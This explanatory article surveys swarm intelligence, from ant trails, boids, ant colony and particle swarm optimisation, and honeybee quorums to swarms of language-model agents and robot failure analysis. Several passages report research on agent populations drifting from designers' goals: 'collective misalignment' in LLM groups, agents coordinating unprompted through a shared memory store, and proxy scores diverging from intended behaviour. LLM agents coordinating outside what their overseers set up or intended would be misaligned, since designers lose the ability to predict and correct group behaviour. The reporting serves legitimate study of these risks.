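# Swarms of agents without central control: how they search, survive failures and drift from their intended goal

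## What a swarm is, and where its goal is kept

A swarm is a population of agents that act on local information, without a central controller. Ant colonies, honeybee swarms, fish schools and starling flocks are natural swarms. Since the 1980s engineers have made artificial ones, first as computer animation and later as search algorithms and groups of small robots. The newest consist of programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. Engineers like swarms because the loss of any single part does not stop the group, and because they can add members without redesigning the rest. The drawback is that, without a controller, no part of the group is necessarily working towards the goal the engineers intended.

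### Many members, local rules, no leader

*Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) lists the usual features of a swarm. It has many members, either identical or of a few types. Each member follows simple, usually partly random rules that use only local information, which members pass to one another directly or through their surroundings. The order observed in the group results from these interactions. For Dorigo and Birattari, the defining property is that members coordinate their actions without a coordinator inside the group or a controller outside it. Because members are interchangeable, a working one can replace one that fails.

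Few real systems have all of these features in full. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, proposed five criteria for robots: autonomy, large numbers, few distinct types, individuals that are weak relative to the task, and short-range sensing and communication. Şahin meant them as measures of degree and warned against using them as a checklist. Most people would accept 10 to 20 robots as a swarm, while robot football teams mostly do not qualify, because someone assigns each player a role before the match. Şahin also allowed designers to load a common program onto every robot through a global channel, which matters for anyone hoping to correct a swarm later, so long as the robots do not use that channel to coordinate.

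Some engineers who work with language models now also use "swarm" for the opposite arrangement, a team under an orchestrator, which is not a swarm by the older definition. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates the subagents, monitors the global state and assembles the final answer. In the strictest version, which *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a star, the agents never communicate with each other, and all control and feedback pass through the orchestrator. Such a team is comparatively easy to direct toward a goal, because the goal can be written down in one place and one process can compare results with it.

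The term "swarm intelligence" has been used loosely since Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced it in 1989 for collections of simple robots that they called cellular robotic systems. According to Şahin, Beni coined it as a "buzz word", and researchers in insect behaviour and optimisation then adopted it so widely that roboticists needed a new term, "swarm robotics", for their own work.

Insect researchers found that no individual directs the colony. Early naturalists supposed that the queen gathered information from the colony and gave the workers orders, and as late as the 1980s two researchers argued that the queen of one paper wasp species set the pace for her workers. Later findings overturned that claim, as *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) recounts. No insect has a map of what the colony is producing. An ant has about 20 elementary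 behaviours and chooses among them according to what it meets.

Four terms describe how behaviour of that kind adds up to something organised:

- Positive feedback is a process in which a choice becomes more likely the more often it has been made. Ants that follow a scent trail add scent to it, which draws more ants.
- Negative feedback weakens a choice over time or with use. The scent evaporates, or the food at the end of the trail runs out.
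- Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 to explain how termites build: each addition changes the local shape of the nest, and the new shape prompts the next addition.
- Emergence is the appearance, in the group, of properties that no member has alone and no rule spells out.

Wasp nests show the last two together. A paper wasp is much more likely to add a cell in a corner where three walls already stand than to start a new row. In a simulation, wasps that perceived only the 26 cells around them and followed rules of this sort built nests that resemble real ones.

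### Three rules that make a flock

The best-known artificial example is a piece of computer graphics. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting a path for each one. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in descending order of priority:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from nearby flockmates that are too close.
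2. Velocity matching: match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring: steer towards the average position of nearby flockmates.

At each step, every rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction. Averaging the requests worked tolerably in open air, but near an obstacle two opposite requests could cancel out and leave the boid flying straight at it. Reynolds therefore set a limit on each boid's acceleration. The program takes the most urgent request first, then the next, adding up their sizes until they reach the limit, and trims the last request to fit. In an emergency, avoiding the wall can use all the available acceleration, leaving none for flock centring at that step.

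Boids released near one another bunch together, spread out enough to avoid crowding and settle on a common heading. Small flocks merge into larger ones. A large flock can split around a pillar without a rule for splitting, because each boid stays close to its neighbours and is unaffected by the position of the rest of the flock.

The restriction to nearby boids matters a great deal in those rules. In an earlier version, Reynolds gave each boid more information by steering it towards the centre of the entire flock. This made the group's behaviour worse, because the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on that point at once. He concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on each member having a limited, local view.

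The three rules alone yield what Reynolds called "happy aimless flocking", but a film needs a flock that follows direction. An animator might, in his example, want the flock to enter from the left at 2.3 seconds, turn upward at 3.5 and be out of the frame by 4.0. To get such a shot, he added a "migratory urge", a target point or direction that the animation script passes to every boid and moves ahead of the flock. Even then, he wrote of spending a lot of time on "uncooperative flocks". In an interview for Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics*, Reynolds recalled that the model had about ten parameters, that changing one always meant changing others, and that he needed a great many tests to get the motion he wanted.

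### Where the goal is

The plan for the shot was in the script and in the animator's head. Each boid had a distance to keep, a velocity to match, a local centre to approach and a point to fly towards. No boid had any representation of the frame or the four-second mark, so only someone watching the screen could tell that the flock had left too late.

The same division holds for designed swarms generally. Şahin defines swarm robotics as the study of how to design agents so that "a desired collective behavior emerges" from local interactions. The desired behavior is the designers' intended goal for the whole population, and it stays with them. Each agent gets a local rule, an instruction it can follow using only what it senses or what others tell it. The designers have to guess which local rule will achieve the goal, then run the swarm and check the result. The swarm can do something they didn't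 intend even when every agent follows its rule perfectly.

Ant colonies, by contrast, had no designer; natural selection shaped their rules. A biologist can ask whether a colony feeds itself well, but not whether it does what someone intended. Insects are therefore good evidence about mechanisms, such as how feedback commits a colony to one choice, but only indirect evidence about how swarms depart from a designer's intention.

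In the strict sense, "drift" means that collective behaviour has moved away from the intended goal. A goal in a designer's head is hard to measure, so researchers often measure something else, such as a score that stands in for the goal. For example, *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) graded simulated flocks with a cohesion score that is highest when all the boids sit on a single point. Boids piled on one point are not the intended flock, and the paper paired cohesion with a separation score that penalises crowding. The gap between a score and a goal is rarely this easy to see or fix.

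A swarm's behaviour can also be compared with what its members would have chosen alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports on populations of 24 copies of the same language model, whose members interact until they agree on one of two words. The researchers first measured how often a single agent with an empty memory picked each word, then ran the population 1,000 times and counted how often it reached consensus on each. Interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial leaning, sometimes produced a collective preference where individuals had almost none, and sometimes overrode the leaning. The researchers call this collective misalignment, although no designer had asked for either word. A population can depart from its members' leanings and still serve the intended goal, for instance when the members share a bias that the designers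 want removed, and it can also fail to serve that goal while reproducing those leanings.

### How far language-model agents fit

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and exchanges messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop of reasoning and acting. Such an agent is much more complex than a boid.

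Simplicity may be the less serious obstacle, though. Şahin's criterion is that agents be weak relative to the task, however complex their hardware or software. Garnier and colleagues make a similar point about insects, which are complex animals but still cannot supervise a colony. Similarly, a language model that can write a good program is weak relative to a large project if it sees only a small part of it.

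The requirement that agents use only local information is harder to meet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as forms of stigmergy among language-model agents, and in the broad sense they are. But an agent with access to a shared document can often read all of it, whereas a scent trail affects only the ants that cross it. Some agents also receive a written statement of the overall goal, which boids and ants never do. This narrows the gap between the goal and the local rules but doesn't close it, because each agent still has to interpret the statement using the information it has, and the statement may leave out part of what the designers meant.

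Agents can also coordinate through a shared medium that nobody set up for the purpose. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments in which four agents shared a writable store. Two agents held complementary halves of a computation, and the other two had self-contained tasks. The researchers did not tell the agents that the store was shared or ask them to collaborate, but agents running some models coordinated through it anyway. For one of these models, coordination depended on a routine instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Agents coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds with the instruction and in 1 of 50 without it. A second researcher rebuilt the environment from a written protocol and got the same result. An engineer who added or deleted that instruction to change how carefully one agent works could therefore change the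 group's behaviour without meaning to.

Several projects do apply the classical conditions to language models. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) introduced a test, also named SwarmBench, in which agents see only a small area around them and can communicate only locally. *Waggle* (2026) trains a single anonymous local rule that every agent runs independently. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), a language model makes the decisions at three points in a conventional controller for foraging robots, and the rest of the controller is unchanged.

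Rahman and colleagues compared the two kinds of system. They programmed flocking and an ant colony search in the conventional way, then rebuilt both with OpenAI's Swarm, an experimental framework for language-model agents, using a GPT model accessed over the internet. The flocking test had three boids and five time steps, and the ant test had a short path and a long one, over 18 rounds. They ran each version 30 times.

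| | Conventional code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking, total time | 3.53 s | 1,054.41 s |
| Ant colony, total time | 10.02 s | 1,618.48 s |
| Short path chosen: early, middle, late rounds | 61.1%, 71.7%, 72.8% | 52.2%, 86.7%, 100% |

Flocking took roughly 300 times as long with the language model, and the flocks were worse, with lower cohesion and separation and more variation between runs. Most of the time was spent waiting for the model to respond, as the 1,350 prompts averaged about 0.8 seconds each, not much more than the delay the researchers measured for a single short call. Sending prompts in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

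This may not have been much of a swarm. It had only three boids. In the language-model version, an "agent" was a single rule rather than a whole boid or ant, so each boid needed three agents. The flocking prompts listed the other boids and relied on the model to ignore those outside a given radius, whereas Reynolds had filtered out distant flockmates before the rules ran. Rahman and colleagues argue that the design preserves decentralisation because each agent answers only its own prompt. That is partly right, but whoever writes a prompt decides what it contains.

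In the ant colony study, the language model beat the conventional code on all four measures. Conventional ants catch up if they have longer, choosing the short path about 98% of the time by round 200, and even 500 rounds took only 10.25 seconds. The prompt also explains much of the result. It gave the model the current round and the total number of rounds, with instructions to explore early, shift in the middle and exploit the better path late. One of the four measures, "learning efficiency", was how closely each run followed that schedule. Under an earlier prompt, which gave little more than path lengths and scent levels, the model did not explore at all. The researchers got the behaviour they wanted by writing its schedule into the local rule, which relied on a round count that ants don't have.

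## How a swarm explores and commits to what it finds

A searching swarm must balance exploration, which means trying enough alternatives to have a good chance of finding a good one, against exploitation, which means concentrating its members on the best one found so far. If the swarm concentrates too early, it settles for whatever it found first, and if it never does, it gets little use from its discoveries. In real ants, the shift from exploration to exploitation comes from the way scent builds up on the ground rather than from a schedule.

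### A short branch and a long one

Biologists worked out the mechanism with bridge experiments. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave ant colonies a bridge with two branches between the nest and food, one longer than the other. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, show the results of 14 trials in which the long branch was twice as long as the short one, and the colony chose the short branch in most of them.

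An ant colony can come to favor the shorter of two branches without any ant having to walk both and compare them. The first ants to reach the fork find no scent on either side, so they split about evenly. Every ant lays scent on the way out and on the way back. Those that happen to take the short branch in both directions return to the nest first. By then the short branch carries the scent of complete round trips, while many ants on the long branch are still walking. The next ants to leave the nest meet more scent on the short branch, so more of them take it and add to the scent. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, call this head start the differential length effect.

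A simple formula describes the choice at the fork. Let A and B be the numbers of ants that have crossed each branch so far, as a stand-in for the scent they left. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

The constant k sets how many ants must cross before scent has much influence, and the exponent n sets how strongly ants favour the more heavily marked side. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) reports that simulations match the experiments well when k is about 20 and n is about 2. Suppose 30 ants have crossed A and 10 have crossed B. Then (20 + 30)^2 is 2,500 and (20 + 10)^2 is 900, so the next ant takes A with probability 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74.

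The same three-to-one ratio has a different effect at other stages of the search. After three crossings of A and one of B, the formula gives 0.55, close to a coin toss. After 300 and 100, it gives 0.88. Early ants therefore explore almost freely and later ones mostly follow the ants before them, although every ant applies the same rule and none knows how long the search has been running. Because the choice is statistical, a colony occasionally gets stuck on the long branch when ants happen to mark it first.

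In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) tested whether n describes the individual ant. Earlier researchers had fitted the formula to the traffic of whole colonies and found exponents from 2 to 4, depending on the set-up. A colony can only settle on one branch if n is greater than 1. Perna and colleagues tracked individual ants in an empty arena, some 600,000 movements in all, and estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already passed. They found a proportional response, equivalent to n = 1, in which an ant turns towards the side with more scent by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their total.

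The sharper choice comes from the ants' unsteady walking. On the way to a fork, an ant takes many steps, each with a slight pull towards the stronger scent and a random error. The pull adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. By the time the ant arrives, a weak preference has become a fairly reliable one. In a simulated bridge where ants followed the proportional rule, about 70% of them ended up on the same branch. That figure is not directly comparable with results from the laboratory bridges, where ants also respond to the walls. Still, the simulation shows that two different local rules can produce much the same collective choice, so an observer cannot infer the rule by watching the group.

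### Ant colony optimisation

Computer scientists turned trail-following into a search method in the early 1990s. The usual test case is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Checking every tour is impractical even for short lists, since 20 cities allow about 60 million billion tours.

In ant colony optimisation, each link between two cities carries a number T, its artificial scent, which starts at the same small value everywhere. In each round, a set of simulated ants start from random cities and build complete tours. An ant chooses its next city j from those it has not yet visited, with probability

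P(j) = T(j)^a × (1/d(j))^b / sum of T(c)^a × (1/d(c))^b over all unvisited cities c

Here T(j) is the scent on the link to city j and d(j) is the length of that link. The formula is a relative of the one for the bridge, except that simulated ants also take distance into account. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every link:

T ← (1 − e) × T + sum of Q/L over the ants that used the link

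The first term represents evaporation at rate e. The second represents the deposit, where Q is a constant and L is the length of an ant's whole tour, so shorter tours leave more scent on each link.

In their paper on stigmergy, Dorigo and colleagues give values that worked well in experiments: a = 1, b = 5, e = 0.5 and Q = 100, with as many ants as cities. With Q at 100, a tour of length 50 adds 2 units of scent to each of its links, and a tour of length 40 adds 2.5. Suppose an ant has two cities left, one at distance 1 with 1 unit of scent on the link, the other at distance 2 with 10 units. With the exponent b at 5, the ant picks the nearer city about 76% of the time, despite its weaker trail. With b at 1, it picks the nearer city only about 17% of the time, because the stronger trail left by earlier ants now outweighs the distance.

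Neither influence works by itself. If a is zero, the ants ignore scent, and each one tends to go to the closest remaining city and learns nothing from the others. If b is zero, the ants follow only the scent and soon all produce the same mediocre tour.

The evaporation rate controls the balance between exploration and exploitation more directly. The first tours are mostly random, so the first trails contain little information and have to fade before the swarm can improve. At e = 0.5, a link that no ant uses loses 99.9% of its scent in ten rounds, while at e = 0.1 it keeps about 35%. Slow evaporation therefore preserves early trails that formed by chance. Fast evaporation makes it hard for a few ants to build a trail, because the scent disappears before others can reinforce it. Real Argentine ants lay a long-lasting scent, but Bonabeau and colleagues report that computer scientists found it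 essential to make the artificial version evaporate faster than is biologically plausible.

Later versions added more direct controls. In Ant Colony System, each ant takes the most attractive link with a fixed probability and otherwise draws at random using the formula above, so raising that probability reduces exploration. Each ant also removes a little scent from the link it just crossed, which makes the others more likely to try different tours within the same round. MAX–MIN Ant System sets a minimum and maximum amount of scent for each link, so that no link becomes certain or impossible to choose.

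In both of these versions, only one ant adds scent at the end of a round, usually the one with the best tour in that round or in the whole run. Identifying that ant requires comparing all the tours, which no member of a real colony could do. Two of the most successful ant algorithms therefore include a small central step, which makes them less decentralised than real ants. They also have an advantage over most swarms, because their designers want a short tour and a program can measure a tour's length exactly, so the added scent rewards very nearly what the designers intended.

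The basic version of ant colony optimisation does poorly on large problems, and competitive versions improve each tour with small changes, such as swapping two cities. The method also does worse than other methods on problems generated uniformly at random. Scent accumulates on links that many good tours share, so it does not help choose between links when a large number are equally likely to belong to a good tour.

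Exploration remains useful after the swarm has found a good answer, because weakly marked links stay available if conditions change. Engineers applied this to communication networks, where software agents travel between switching stations and reinforce the routes where they met little delay. When traffic surged suddenly in a simulation, one such system, AntNet, carried as much data as the best competing method, with a much lower average delay.

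### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation grew out of simulated flocks like those of Reynolds. It suits problems whose answer is a set of numbers, such as the dimensions of a part. Each particle is a candidate answer moving through the space of possible answers. It remembers the best point it has visited, p, and learns the best point that any of its neighbours has visited, g. In the version that Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), in *Particle swarm optimization*, describe with an "inertia weight" w, the program updates each particle's velocity v and position x as follows:

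v ← w × v + r1 × (p − x) + r2 × (g − x)

x ← x + v

The program draws new random numbers r1 and r2 at every step, so each particle swings irregularly around the two points that attract it. The original algorithm had no inertia weight, and with the usual settings its particles sped up without limit unless the programmer capped their speed.

The weight w sets how long a particle keeps moving in its old direction. Without the two attractions, a particle would keep about 35% of its velocity after ten steps if w were 0.9, and about 0.01% if w were 0.4. Researchers got the best results by starting w near 0.9, so that particles range widely, and gradually reducing it towards 0.4, so that they settle. Rahman and colleagues wrote this kind of schedule into their prompt. The schedule requires every particle to follow a common clock.

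A swarm's search also depends on which particles share information. If every particle receives the best point found by the entire swarm, the population converges quickly, but it is more likely to converge on a point that is only the best in its vicinity. If each particle receives information from just two neighbours in a ring, the search is slower but more thorough, because groups of particles can examine different regions at the same time before the rest gradually move to a better one. Poli and colleagues report good overall results for an intermediate arrangement, a grid in which each particle has four neighbours, although no arrangement was best on every problem.

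### How honeybees choose a nest

Ants can split between two trails and particles can finish in several places, but a honeybee swarm must choose a single home. When a strong colony divides, the queen and about half of the workers leave the hive and cluster on a branch, and the whole cluster must then fly together to the new site. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described how the bees choose it in a 2006 article for American Scientist, drawing on a decade of observations and experiments.

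Of up to 10,000 bees in the cluster, only a few hundred search. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle run gives the distance. Scouts dance more circuits for better sites, often 100 or more after a first visit to an excellent cavity. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) found that dancers also vary their pace by changing how long they take to circle back between waggle runs. Livelier and longer dances recruit more scouts, who visit the site and may dance for it in turn. This is positive feedback again, but the strength of each bee's contribution depends on her assessment of the site, whereas an Argentine ant on the bridge reinforces the short branch mainly by returning sooner.

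In one swarm of July 1997, the scouts advertised 11 sites during about 16 hours of dancing over three days. By the halfway point they had reported all 11, and none dominated. One site then gradually gained support until all the dances were for it. To find out whether swarms choose well, the researchers took them to a nearly treeless island off Maine and offered them five nest boxes. Four held 15 litres, a mediocre volume, and one held 40. Nearly every swarm chose the large box, although the scouts never found it first. Once they did, the number of visitors there rose faster than it had at the other boxes, where numbers fell.

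Part of that fall comes from bees interrupting each other. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2011) describes a signal with which one scout discourages another from dancing. The sender follows a dancer for about three circuits, butts her, almost always with the head, and gives two or three vibrations of about a fifth of a second each. In cross inhibition, supporters of one site use this signal to suppress the dances for another. This negative feedback targets rival sites, whereas evaporation weakens every scent trail alike. In the researchers' model, simulated bees could not choose between two sites unless the factions could silence one another, according to National Geographic's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*.

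A swarm ends its search when enough scouts are at one site, even if the dancers still disagree. In experiments that offered swarms two identical, excellent boxes in different directions, the bees regularly took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. They began preparing for flight once observers could see 15 or more bees together at one of the boxes. Scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, so 15 at the box means that roughly 150 are visiting it.

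Such a threshold is called a quorum, and the researchers tested the idea by making a quorum harder to reach. They put five identical boxes side by side, so the scouts attracted to that spot spread across five entrances. The four swarms in the test took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 when there was only one box. Once scouts reach a quorum, those returning to the swarm make a high-pitched piping signal that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles. Warming usually takes an hour or more, which is often long enough for the remaining disagreement to fade.

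A larger quorum makes the swarm's choice slower but more accurate. If three scouts were enough, the swarm could settle on a mediocre cavity before any scout had found a better one, and in the five-box trials a mediocre box always had a head start. A much larger quorum would give sites found later more time to attract scouts, but the swarm would hang exposed on its branch for longer. A quorum also lets the swarm commit without counting votes across the whole population, since only the scouts at a site need to sense how crowded it is. How they do so was still unknown in 2006.

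### Language-model agents that search together

Language-model agents can tell each other about discoveries in far more detail than a scent trail or a dance allows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) is one of the few direct tests of whether this improves a search. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

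The coordinating agents, using Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents, an apparent threefold advantage.

Most of the advantage seems to come from where the agents looked. The researchers confined the independent agents to the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search anywhere, and roughly half of its finds lay outside the core. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The experiment did not include independent agents that were free to search everywhere, so it can't show how much of the result came from the agents talking to each other and how much from being able to move on to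 easier parts of the code.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both the swarm's 266 and the independent agents' 21. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but the swarm found more than half of the flaws that the independent agents did. The independent agents' other nine flaws show that the swarm missed some in code it was free to examine, even though it used four times as many tokens.

Some of the swarm's behaviour looks like useful self-organisation. Agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the group was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. But copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choices, which narrows what a large group explores.

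The arbiter did not tell the other agents where to search, so exploration remained decentralised. Unusually for a swarm, however, it alone decided whether to accept each submission, whereas scouts decide collectively when they gather at a cavity. The quality of the final count therefore depended on the arbiter's judgment.

When a group searches for flaws, one agent's oversight also does not spoil another's work. Anthropic's second test removed that advantage. Groups of 10 to 80 agents, sharing a forum and a code repository, had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent submitted its changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the common version. The researchers recorded what fraction the group had merged by the end.

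The fraction of pull requests that agents merged fell as the groups grew, and steeply for the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. So the older models explored many possible additions to the game but could not commit to a common version.

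Newer models merged most of their proposed changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. The merge rate measures coordination, not success, and every model produced poor games, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast for human players. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

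### Training the local rule

Anthropic's agents had to improvise their coordination from a general prompt. In *Waggle*, a September 2026 paper, the rule that all agents share is instead a small language model trained to coordinate. Each agent sees the task, its private information, an action it might take, messages from its immediate neighbours, any position it has already committed to and its remaining budget. It does not see the size of the group, and its neighbours appear under arbitrary labels rather than names. In a single decision, the agent chooses an action, what to tell its neighbours and whether to change its commitment.

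The messages have some of the properties of a scent trail. Each one carries a claim, with values for how new it is, how much support and conflicting evidence it has, and how long it will last. Ordinary code deletes messages when their time runs out. It also stops an agent from strengthening a claim just by repeating it, and each repetition shortens the claim's remaining life. An agent's new claims must match evidence it holds itself. In an ant colony, by contrast, every passing ant strengthens a trail, whether or not it has learned anything about the route.

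Training starts with examples of good decisions by GPT-4o, a larger model that sees only the same local view. The small model learns to imitate them. It also learns to make the same decision when the researchers shuffle the order of its neighbours or change their labels, and to predict how the signals around it will change in the next round. After training, the researchers discard the extra parts of the model used only for these last two tasks.

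The main test, SILO-BENCH, distributes the information needed for a task among the agents, each of which can communicate with only a few others. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |
| Agent Distillation, a rival training method | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Simple messages between neighbours | 74.7 | 67.0 | 14.3 |
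| No communication | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |

The hand-written rule came fairly close to Waggle in groups of 16 and 32, but at 64 it was barely better than no communication, and extra rounds of interaction alone were not enough to match Waggle. In groups of four and eight agents, the simpler methods solved every task and Waggle solved 97.9%, although Waggle used fewer messages. Training the rule therefore helped mainly in large groups. Even with the trained rule, 64 agents solved 87.6% of the easiest class of tasks but only 17.1% of the hardest. In separate runs without further training, success fell from 68.5% with 64 agents to 56.8% with 128.

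The researchers also tested whether a group could abandon a position after committing to it. Late in a run, they introduced evidence that contradicted the agents' answer, and they counted a recovery when the agents reopened the question and built a new answer that the evidence supported. Groups trained only to imitate the larger model recovered in 80.0% of cases, and fully trained groups recovered in 88.5%.

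This ability depended heavily on the ordinary code around the model. When the researchers removed the handling of conflicting evidence, or made commitments irreversible, recovery collapsed. When they stopped old messages from expiring, most groups still recovered but took longer to form a new answer and clear out obsolete claims. The designers wrote all these mechanisms by hand, and training taught the agents when to use them.

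## Surviving the loss of members

Engineers expect swarms to cope well when members break down, get lost or die, for several reasons. Swarms have spare members, so most losses leave enough of them for the job. They have no controller whose failure would stop everyone. Their members are simple, so they have fewer parts to break and their faults are easier to analyse. The survivors can also take over the lost members' work without anyone reassigning them.

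### Counting the spares

Reliability engineers describe spare capacity with a k-out-of-n model, in which a system of n members works as long as at least k of them do. If each member works with probability p, independently of the others, the reliability R of the whole system is

R = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i members are working.

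If a swarm has ten members that fail independently and each work with probability 0.9, and a task needs at least seven of them, the swarm's reliability (the probability that enough members work) is about 0.987. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly ten (0.349), nine (0.387), eight (0.194) or seven (0.057) members work. With seven members and no spares, all would have to work, and the reliability would be 0.9^7, or about 0.478. Spares help much less when a task needs almost every member. If the task needed nine of the ten, the reliability would be only 0.736.

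If the ten members depend on a controller that also works with probability 0.9, the reliability falls to 0.9 × 0.987, or about 0.888, and no number of extra members can raise it above 0.9. This is why engineers warn against a single point of failure, but the calculation assumes that the controller has no backup. With two such controllers, either of which is sufficient, the probability that at least one works is 0.99, and the total reliability rises to about 0.977. A swarm's advantage is therefore greatest where engineers can't duplicate the controller, or where members are likely to lose contact with it.

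### How insect colonies reassign work

Having enough survivors is of little use if they all keep doing their old jobs. In insect colonies, a common explanation of how workers change jobs is the response threshold, the level of a stimulus at which a worker becomes likely to start a task. The stimulus might be the hunger signals of larvae or the temperature of the nest. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* sets out a version based on a model by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg. A worker with threshold h takes up a task with stimulus s with probability

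P = s^m / (s^m + h^m)

where the exponent m sets how sharply the response rises around the threshold. In each period the stimulus grows by a fixed amount and falls in proportion to the share of workers on the task. A neglected task therefore becomes more urgent until it draws in workers with higher thresholds.

For example, suppose that m is 2 and that a task needs a fifth of the colony's workers at any time to hold its stimulus steady. The colony has 20 workers with a threshold of 5 and 80 with a threshold of 20. The stimulus settles at about 6.4, where the first group spends about 62% of its time on the task and the second about 9%. If a predator then eats the 20 low-threshold workers, the stimulus climbs to 10 and the other 80 spend 20% of their time on the task, so a fifth of the workforce is again working on it at any time. No ant has to notice the loss or know how many nestmates remain.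 However, the stimulus stays higher than before, so if it represents the larvae's hunger, they remain hungrier.

Some ants behave much as the model predicts. In *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) removed workers from colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a species in which many workers do very little. When they removed highly active workers, inactive ones replaced them, but the colonies did not replace the inactive workers they lost. *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* reports a similar pattern in ants, with the least active 10% of workers doing more while the most active 10% were inactive.

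Bumble bees compensate for lost members differently. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most active bees from colonies and then increased the need for defence or temperature control. Bees that were already active did more, while the idle bees stayed idle. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* compared the threshold model with colonies that mixed workers of different genotypes, ages or body types, and found that the model could not explain the results by itself. Colonies evidently have other ways besides thresholds to reallocate work without a manager.

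A colony that has coped with one loss by reallocating its workers may be less able to cope with another. In *Shift in distribution of division of labour in chronically stressed honeybee colonies*, colonies at first absorbed stress by keeping task assignments flexible. After a cold shock, however, the chronically stressed colonies lost more workers, and the survivors switched tasks faster, which left a higher proportion of foragers.

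### A failure analysis of a robot swarm

Robots offer a more direct test because engineers know what each part is supposed to do. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) observed that researchers often claimed that swarms are robust but less often supported the claim with evidence. They analysed a swarm designed to find and surround a beacon, much as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill.

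The robots in this swarm have no data on their own positions. Each one regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its immediate neighbours over a short-range wireless link. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still reach the missing one. If the number is at or below a threshold, usually two or three, the robot treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns back. Once it has reconnected, it sets off in a random direction. A robot that can detect the beacon turns back whenever it loses a connection, regardless of the threshold. This difference in movement draws the whole swarm towards the beacon.

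Winfield and Nembrini had tested the algorithm extensively in simulation and less so on laboratory robots. For the failure analysis, they listed six faults that might affect one or a few robots and worked out what each would do to five group behaviours.

| Fault in a few robots | Staying together; keeping a wireless network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles; surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
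| Motors | No effect | Serious | Serious |
| Communication | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors | No effect | No effect | Minor |
| Beacon sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Control system | Minor | Serious at worst | Serious at worst |
| Everything | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. Complete failure did the least harm to the group, because the others steer around a dead robot. A robot with dead motors and a working radio does far more harm. It remains part of the network, so the others try to stay in contact with it, and it can hold the whole swarm in place. Spare members are a poor defence against such partial failures, which leave a member active but behaving wrongly.

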